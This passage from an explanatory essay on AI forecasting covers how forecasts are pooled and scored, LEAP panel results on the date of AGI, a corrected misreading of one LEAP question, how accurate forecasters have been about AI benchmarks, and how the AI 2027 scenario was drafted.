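|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 10% | 20.3% | 9.4% |
| **0.01%**, 10%, 50% | 10% | 20.0% | 2.2% |
| 1%, 10%, **90%** | 10% | 33.7% | 17.8% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest forecasts when the others are small. It suits a reader who thinks one of the three forecasts is right but doesn't know which. The geometric mean of odds also takes account of the difference between 1% and 0.01%, which is very large to anyone who works with rare events. It has the useful property that if new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds double too. But a single careless answer near zero can drag it down.

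The median limits the effect of careless answers because it ignores how far they are from the middle. The superforecasters' median in the XPT would have been the same if the third of them with the highest estimates had thought extinction almost certain. Those estimates would matter to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention.

The choice of pooling rule makes a large difference when a group splits into camps. In the adversarial collaboration, the two camps' final medians were 20% and 0.12%. Their mean is 10%, while their geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. Neither pooled figure matches a view that many participants held, so publishing both medians is more informative.

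All three rules keep the combined forecast between the lowest and highest individual forecasts, but sometimes it should lie outside that range. If three people start at 50% and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that moves them to 70%, someone who knew all three pieces would multiply the three odds of 7/3 together and reach 93%. The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the IARPA tournament, gained accuracy by pushing its pooled forecasts towards 0% or 100% for this reason. Doing the same with forecasts about AI in 2050 would be risky, because the forecasters have mostly read the same papers and the adjustment would count the same evidence several times.

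### LEAP and the date of AGI

In June 2025, FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends a new set of questions, called a wave, to the same people about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts whom policymakers might consult: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. FRI planned to continue the waves until 2028.

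The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. For most quantities, panelists give a median and a 25th and 75th percentile, so FRI can separate each person's uncertainty from the disagreement between people. Uncertainty and disagreement each account for about half of the total variation, so the experts would still be very uncertain about the future even if they all gave the same median.

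Participants also write rationales for their forecasts, which totalled 1.7 million words in the first three waves. These help readers see whether two people who both say 10% mean the same thing. In Wave 10, for example, forecasters who doubted that AI would greatly reduce deaths from malaria and tuberculosis often cited poverty and weak health systems rather than limits on AI.

Asking the same people again also shows whether individuals have changed their minds. When the date in AI Impacts' survey moves, some of the change may come from a different set of respondents, whereas LEAP can compare each panelist's answers over time. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, FRI asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from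 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Overall, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point, and 11% fell by more than a point.

Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

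- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

FRI asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that such a system exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. FRI then asked when this would happen, if it did. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

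The experts' forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. They gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100, and a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 if it does (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). FRI's heading for this result includes the phrase "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which is easy to misread as an overall 50% chance.

| Year | Chance, if agreement comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
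|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| **2050** | **50%** | **40%** |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, or in about 2057 if we draw a straight line between those two points. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives about 40% by 2047. These figures are approximate because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. Calculating them exactly would require the individual answers.

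AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, about 15 years before the LEAP experts' date. Yet LEAP's definition is easier to meet in some ways. It leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost five times as much as a person, whereas AI Impacts requires the machine to do every task at a lower cost than human workers. LEAP's definition is harder to meet in other ways, because the system must be on sale and beat very good professionals rather than ordinary workers, and a panel must agree that it qualifies. It is hard to say how much of the 15-year gap comes from the definitions and how much from the people surveyed or the way they answered.

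The definition of AGI varies somewhat even within Wave 8. A footnote to FRI's article describes AGI as outperforming "top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. If the waves end in 2028, FRI will have to reassemble the panel, or find a new one, to vote whenever someone claims that AGI has arrived.

The spring figures appear to be LEAP's latest on the date of AGI, because the next two waves covered other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers Wave 9, on catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, which ended on 7 July 2026.

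### Metaculus and the standing crowd

Metaculus, a forecasting website, keeps its questions open for years, and anyone can join, make a forecast and change it on any day. The site shows a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so it reflects new opinions much sooner than a survey that takes 21 months to appear. But the forecasters are self-selected and the group keeps changing, so when the median moves, it is hard to know whether people changed their minds or different people took part.

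Two Metaculus questions concern AGI. The one with easier requirements asks when a "weakly general" system will arrive. A single program must pass a type of Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam, answer questions about ambiguous sentences and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder question requires a longer and tougher Turing test, high scores on exams and programming problems, and the ability to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. A system could therefore meet LEAP's definition, which ignores physical work, but fail to meet the harder Metaculus requirements because it could not build the car.

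The median date for the harder question moved decades earlier between 2020 and 2024, to around 2031, but has not kept moving earlier. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's question list showed a median of October 2032 for the harder question, from about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for the easier one, from about 1,800.

This doesn't show that AI made little progress in those 19 months. The harder question partly measures robotics, and old forecasts that were never updated still carry some weight. The easier question includes a Turing test modelled on the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019, so forecasters have to predict whether anyone will organise a suitable test as well as whether a machine could pass it. Detailed criteria like these let Metaculus settle a question without a vote, but they also affect the date.

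### Scoring people on what others answer

Metaculus can score its AGI forecasts only when the questions resolve. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. They propose also scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgements.

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Tetlock introduced in 2021, is one way to score forecasts that have no outcome yet. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate, and each member tries to predict the other group's median forecast. If *r* is a person's report and *m* is the other group's median, the person's penalty can be (*r* − *m*)², which is the Brier score with the median in place of the outcome. The organisers can calculate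 it the same day.

This gives people a reason to study the evidence if they expect the other group to study it too. Suppose two strangers must each guess the height of a tower, and they win a prize if their guesses match. Both will probably try to work out its real height, because they cannot talk to agree on a made-up number.

Reciprocal scoring is strictly proper for predictions about another group's forecasts, but it does not reward people for reporting their own beliefs about the world. A forecaster who privately gives a catastrophe a 2% chance and expects the other group's median to be 10% does best by reporting 10%. FRI dealt with this in the XPT by asking forecasters for both their own probability and their prediction of the other group's median.

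Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method in two studies. In the first, which used questions whose answers could be checked, people rewarded for predicting other forecasters' answers were about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the events. In the second, superforecasters estimated how many deaths different Covid-19 policies would prevent, which can't be checked directly because nobody can observe the same country both with and without a policy. The first study is better evidence, but it covers short-range questions on which forecasters had some experience. No one has shown that the method works for events many decades away.

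In the XPT, participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower chances of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If this skill goes together with accuracy about the world, the lower numbers deserve more trust. But the result could also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Participants whose views lie near the middle of the group will then predict it well without any special insight, while those with extreme views will do badly even if they are right.

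Drazen Prelec, a psychologist and economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed a different method in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The score has two parts:

score = ln(*x*ₐ/*ȳ*ₐ) + Σ *x*ₖ ln(*y*ₖ/*x*ₖ)

Here *a* is the answer the person gave, *x*ₖ is the share of people who gave answer *k*, *y*ₖ is the share this person predicted, and *ȳ*ₐ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for *a*. The first part rewards an answer that is more common than the group predicted. The second part penalises inaccurate predictions, and its highest possible value is zero.

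Suppose researchers are asked whether AGI will exist by 2035. Thirty per cent say yes, and each predict that 25% of respondents will say yes. The other 70% say no, and each predict that 18% will say yes. The pooled prediction for "yes" is then about 20%. Since 30% actually said yes, that answer scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about +0.41. "No" was less common than predicted and scores −0.13. The second part of the score subtracts 0.01 from those who said yes and 0.04 from those who said no.

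The "yes" side scores higher although it is the minority, but this does not make it right about AGI. Prelec's proof shows that people can expect to score highest by answering honestly, provided everyone else does too. It assumes that people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes AGI will arrive by 2035 will then expect the group to underestimate how common that belief is, and so expect to score highest by admitting to it. The proof also requires a large group whose members share the same general picture of how opinions arise, and real respondents may not share one.

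Experiments support the claim about honesty. In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec asked more than 2,000 psychologists about bad research practices. Among those given an incentive based on the truth serum, 1.7% admitted to having falsified data, compared with 0.6% of the rest. The incentive was a promise that honest answers would raise a donation to charity, so the study tested whether people respond to such a promise, not whether they can work out the formula.

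A related method can find the right answer when most of a crowd is wrong. In 2017, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy asked people whether Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania and how they thought others would answer. Most said yes. Those who knew that the capital was Harrisburg also knew that many others would make this mistake, so "no" was more common than the crowd had predicted. The method chooses the answer that is more common than predicted, which here was correct. It works only if some people know the answer and know that others do not, and there may be no such people for the date of AGI.

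Reciprocal scoring is even more exposed to errors that the whole group shares. In the experiment with answers in the form "1 in X", the public's estimates of extinction risk depended heavily on how the researchers asked. If the people who saw the same version were split into two groups, each group could predict the other's median quite well, so both the high and the low estimate would receive excellent scores. Good forecasters are probably less easily swayed than the public, but if they share a mistaken assumption about AI, they will score well for forecasts that reflect it until events prove them wrong.

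### A 23% share that became a 23% chance

Using other people's answers in place of an outcome can also confuse respondents, and it confused LEAP's own researchers. In the first wave, FRI described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and a household robot can load a dishwasher, but more slowly than most people. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks.

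FRI asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. For the rapid scenario, the average expert answered 23%. But Murphy and colleagues wrote in the white paper, released on 10 November 2025, that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the world being closest to that scenario.

The share of a panel expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability that the scenario will happen. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panelist who is sure that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, even if they think a rapid future has no chance of happening.

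Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, found the mistake after raising other objections to the survey. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Bouchard first objected on 14 November that the "slow" scenario already assumed a great deal of progress and that respondents had no option below it. Bouchard also noticed that FRI had left out the words "best matching" when it reported the results. Connacher Murphy of FRI agreed to restore them but defended treating the answers as probabilities. On 20 November, Bouchard objected to this because respondents had predicted a share of votes.

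Bouchard could not convince FRI of this and handed the argument to another forum writer, known as titotal. By 2 December, FRI had corrected the white paper and its own forum post to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

The difference can be large, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows with several examples. Take an expert who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should expect is

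0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

Since FRI scores this question by squared error, 36% is also her best answer. If FRI used absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. Both answers differ from her own belief about AI, which is 23%.

Few respondents will have done this calculation during a survey that took more than three pages to describe the scenarios. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, later said he had misread the question. Some respondents probably gave the chance of rapid progress, others the chance that "rapid" would win the vote, and others the share FRI asked for. FRI could correct its description of the question, but it couldn't find out which question each person had answered, so the 23% is poor evidence for any of the three.

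FRI asked in this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives it something to score. Karger added that a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make a useful prediction of what his peers will say. He also pointed out that the white paper's five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence, so this question had no large effect on them. That is fair, since the question was one of 18, but it was also one of the few about AI progress as a whole and the one readers were most likely to quote. A copy of the first version on the ETC Journal website still gives the result as a 23% chance.

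The reply to Karger's other argument is that the same answer can reflect different beliefs. A panelist who answers 50% might think that rapid progress is as likely as not and the panel will judge it correctly, or that the panel will vote at random. titotal recommends asking directly for the chance of each scenario, which readers could use, and then asking how the panel will vote, which FRI could score.

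Bouchard's original complaint is harder to settle. FRI says that "best matching" covers futures with less progress than the slow scenario, and Murphy reported that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Bouchard thought it was close to AGI, and noted that the Metaculus forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Readers who disagree this much about what the scenario describes will probably also disagree in 2030 about whether it happened. An experiment could show how much the scenarios influenced people, for instance by giving half the panel a fourth option in which AI barely improves.

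The AGI question of spring 2026 avoids the worst of the confusion because FRI asked for the probability of a majority vote rather than the expected share. The 80% is still a forecast of how the panel will vote. An expert who expects AGI by 2060 should give a later date than her own estimate if she thinks her colleagues will keep raising the standard, and an earlier date if she expects them to mistake an impressive product for AGI.

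## How accurate forecasters have been about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has compared XPT participants' forecasts with outcomes on 38 short-range questions, all resolved by mid-2025. The questions cover AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. FRI wanted to know whether superforecasters or experts had been more accurate, and whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about 2100.

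### Four surprises in AI

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but neither group did well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four results. Three are scores on benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

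| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** | |

If we score the Olympiad as a single yes-or-no question, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and a logarithmic score of −3.8, while the experts get 0.84 and −2.5. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 and −0.69. The two groups' Brier scores are almost equally bad, but their logarithmic scores differ more because they reflect the nearly fourfold ratio between the groups' probabilities.

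One bad score does not show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance still happen about one time in 43, and this may have been one of them. The scoring date also makes both groups look worse. Participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold, so scoring them when it did most penalises those who expected it later. The same forecasts would have earned excellent scores at the end of 2023, when no AI had won gold.

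A single surprise is better evidence about which of two forecasters to believe. Suppose a reader in 2022 thought it equally likely that the experts' or the superforecasters' probabilities were right. The Olympiad result was 3.7 times as likely under the experts' probabilities, so the reader should now think there is a 79% chance that the experts' were right. The same rapid improvement in language models led to all four results, so they aren't independent, and multiplying their ratios together, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, overstates the evidence. If that improvement counts as one surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

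Forecasts of spending may help explain why both groups expected too little. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares participants' answers with estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Superforecasters expected spending on AI training to grow by between 6.4% and 11% a year and experts by between 5.7% and 19.5%, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91.4%. Over three years, growth of 11% a year would multiply spending by about 1.4, while growth of 91.4% a year would multiply it by about 7. Few AI specialists answered these questions, so the "experts" include many people who study other risks. Epoch's figures are also estimates, so the comparison doesn't show who was right.

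Forecasters had underestimated AI progress on benchmarks before. In 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest to forecast, among other things, AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks a year later. AI systems beat the forecasts on both.

### Accuracy across all 38 questions

Participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes.

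Across all topics in the XPT, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

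However, the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. *Long range subjective probability* notes that Tetlock's political experts also struggled to beat simple extrapolation.

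A rule of predicting no change can do well on average and still fail when it matters most. Anyone who assumed in 2022 that AI benchmark scores would stay the same missed all the gains in the table. A ministry that wants warning of sudden changes in AI therefore learns little from the rule's good average accuracy.

FRI found that the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which would place it at roughly the 84th percentile. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median did not correct the AI forecasts, because most participants had erred in the same direction.

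### The AI Digest survey of 2025

People who follow AI closely and expect it to advance quickly might forecast it better. The AI Digest, which publishes a monthly newsletter on AI, surveyed 421 such people on how AI would progress during 2025, recruiting them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

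These forecasters were an unusual group. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Most who had worked on or studied AI had done so for five years or less.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
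| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

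On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code supplied at the start and 1 matches a human expert baseline. The median forecast was very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat too high on SWE-Bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld and Cybench. Epoch read the few dozen explanations respondents gave and found two likely reasons why the Cybench forecasts were too low. Some respondents judged the test to be hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because these could make their models look dangerous.

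The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI's model o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24% while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before this and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the errors nearly cancelled out in the combined forecast. The starting score of 24% also came from OpenAI's own testing, whereas the final result came from Epoch's tests, which often give lower scores. Other benchmarks also changed. The makers of OSWorld revised most of its tasks in July 2025, and the final RE-Bench score covers five of its seven tasks.

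Forecasters were less accurate about revenue. They expected the three companies' revenue to grow to $16 billion, and it reached almost twice that. The forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave respondents an OpenAI figure from August 2024 instead of December. Epoch estimates that the correct combined starting value was $6.4 billion. Many respondents extended a trend of revenue doubling or tripling in a year, but even tripling from the correct value would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew by a factor of 4.8.

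The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rises happened. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as for someone who had answered 50% each time. Many respondents had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people with only basic training in a relevant science. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could score it.)

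More than a third of respondents also chose to give ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answers. On average across the seven questions in the table, 77% of these ranges contained the result, close to the intended 80%. The lowest figure was 58%, for revenue. This is encouraging but not a strong test of calibration, because everyone was forecasting the same seven numbers, and a single surprise, such as one company having an exceptional year, can make many forecasts wrong at once.

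Epoch also compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it by 2030 made more aggressive forecasts on benchmarks and scored slightly worse, averaging −0.014 against 0.059 for the others. The gap was not statistically significant, and it is tiny given that individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. Only 10% of the respondents expected HLMI after 2040, so the comparison provides little evidence about people who expect it in the second half of the century.

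Two people can agree about benchmark scores and still give very different dates for HLMI. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave a median date of around 2031 for AGI, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. According to Epoch, a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark gains reflect progress towards HLMI. The survey's questions about benchmark scores cannot settle that disagreement.

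### Early results from LEAP and the AI Impacts surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) LEAP surveys have begun to produce evidence too. In November and December 2025, FRI asked the panel how well the best AI system would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

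The forecasting error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader pointed out under FRI's post that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while an expert who predicted 14% was expecting about two. The four best models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. FRI's conclusion that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress is still reasonable, but this result alone is weak evidence for it.

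In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked forecasters about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a human expert. At an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. FRI reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The question closes at the end of 2026, so it is too early to call the forecasts wrong, but most of the rise that forecasters expected over eight months appeared in less than three weeks.

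In the same survey, FRI also asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, and the median expert said 2030. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 2026 means a doubling about every seven months. Getting from 3.4 to eight hours takes only slightly more than one doubling, yet the experts allowed at least three years for it. They may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions separately without checking whether the answers were consistent. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a much milder slowdown.

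A forecaster who understood events well can still get no credit under exact resolution rules. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute correctly did not count this, because Anthropic had already released the models. But someone who had predicted early government action was closer to the truth than a "no" would suggest.

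After LEAP's fourth wave, FRI wrote that it looked forward to identifying the most accurate forecasters and seeing what else they believe, but its reports on the eighth and ninth waves do not rank them. The AI Digest does rank its respondents. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, came third, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford came 14th. One year's ranking on a dozen related questions is weak evidence of lasting skill, and the evidence would be stronger if the same people did well again in 2026.

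The AI Impacts surveys are harder to score because the outcome of a single milestone, such as the payment-processing website forecast for 2028, is little evidence of whether a 50% forecast was accurate. A fair test would check whether about half of all the milestones had become feasible by their 50% dates. The 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys are enough for a rough version of this test once their dates have passed, although advances in one system could make many of them feasible at once.

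If forecasters make full use of what they know, they should not be able to predict which way they will change their minds. The forecast date for HLMI has moved earlier in all three rounds since the first, which suggests that researchers keep underestimating progress. But this could easily be chance, since three moves that were each equally likely to be earlier or later would all be earlier one time in eight.

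### From the next three years to 2100

The experts' greater accuracy about AI in 2025 may be a reason to move from the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 towards the experts' 3%, because forecasts for both dates depend on how fast AI improves. Someone who gives catastrophe a low chance because they expect AI to develop slowly loses part of their argument if it develops quickly.

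In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. A forecaster who accepts those figures and learns that progress is rapid rather than slow should raise their estimate of the risk fivefold. If the risk of extinction rises in the same proportion, that would close much of the eightfold gap between the XPT's two groups.

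There are good reasons to move less than this. In FRI's adversarial collaboration, the two sides largely agreed that powerful AI would come but disagreed about what it would do and how society would respond. Benchmark scores from 2025 provide almost no evidence on either question.

The experts may also have done better on AI because they generally expect more from technology. On hydrogen and carbon capture, the median expert was more optimistic than the median superforecaster and further from the truth. If specialists tend to expect a lot from their own subject, they will forecast more accurately in fields that advance quickly than in fields that stall, but this tendency would not make them good judges of extinction risk.

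The Forecasting Research Institute also divided XPT participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of several risks by 2100. More accurate participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the others. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

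This is the best available evidence against using short-range scores to choose between long-range views, but it is not decisive. FRI's measure of accuracy combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so someone who understands AI very well could score badly. Luck also affects scores on 38 questions, which makes real correlations look weaker. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from skill, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. A weak link between skill and beliefs about risk could therefore exist without showing up in these data.

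Experts also disagree about why forecasters keep underestimating AI, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes two of their explanations. Some don't blame the forecasters' methods. Because AI capabilities rise together, they think the misses since 2022 may amount to one large piece of bad luck, and future errors should include overestimates as well as underestimates. Others suspect that good forecasters' usual technique, starting from how often similar things have happened and adjusting slightly, works badly for AI. They think reasoning from a big idea, such as the claim that larger models trained on more data predictably get better, may work better here, although it usually does worse in other fields.

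The AI Digest results fit the second explanation fairly well. Its respondents, many of whom expected very rapid progress, came close on most benchmarks, while LEAP's experts were still far too low on programming problems in late 2025. But the AI Digest respondents forecast only one year ahead, compared with up to three in the XPT, and answered different questions. Asking both groups the same questions over the same period would be a much better test. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best AI forecasting systems have also underestimated AI, although the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds several of them statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in general accuracy.

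A forecaster who predicts benchmark scores well may still be poor at predicting AI's effects on the economy. Epoch notes that RE-Bench consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs running in parallel. A high score therefore does not mean that a company can automate its researchers. Epoch quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The revenue figures are evidence against his view, since companies earned more from AI than even this very optimistic group expected. However, public concern rose much less than the group expected, so the survey does not support a simple rule such as "real effects lag behind".

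*Long range subjective probability* notes that in Tetlock's earlier research both specialists and generalists became less accurate as events became more distant, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the subject. It adds that the research had no data bearing directly on forecasts more than three or five years ahead, though it is commonly misread as showing that such forecasting is futile. For AI, the evidence supports moving the superforecasters' 2022 expectations about capabilities towards faster progress. It supports a much smaller change to anyone's probability of extinction, and hardly any change to the view that two equally accurate people can reasonably disagree about that probability.

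The XPT's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

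## How a single detailed scenario is written and checked: AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, presents a small team's view of the future as a story, whereas a survey condenses many people's views into a few numbers. The story moves forward a few months at a time at first, then month by month. Readers can picture it much more easily than a median date, but it also contains far more statements that could turn out to be false.

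### Drafting

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content of AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. AI Futures Project's *About Us* credits the blogger Scott Alexander with rewriting it in a more engaging style. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that he wrote the first draft in early 2024. The team wrote the scenario partly because they knew of no other that followed AI development all the way through in a way they found plausible. They also wanted to give critics something definite to dispute, and to reach people who would not finish an abstract argument.

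The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario in chronological order, according to the website's note on its methods, copied in BMann Consulting's *AI 2027*. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They say they were not trying to reach any particular ending. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in each of AI governance and technical work.

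For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, AI does so much of the research in the story that extending those trends is no longer a good guide. AI 2027 warns, in an excerpt reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum by the user Manuel, that events in 2027 could plausibly unfold about five times faster or slower than described. A year of events in the story could therefore take ten weeks or five years.

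Five supplements forecast computing power, security, the goals of AI systems, "timelines" (when AI will automate coding) and "takeoff" (how quickly much more powerful AI will follow). Dean finished most of the computing forecast early, and the team used it directly in the story. They also listed several hypotheses about the AIs' goals and used the one they thought most likely. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. Lifland told AXRP that these two forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning, although the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones. The timelines model therefore did not produce the 2027 date and is not independent evidence for that date.

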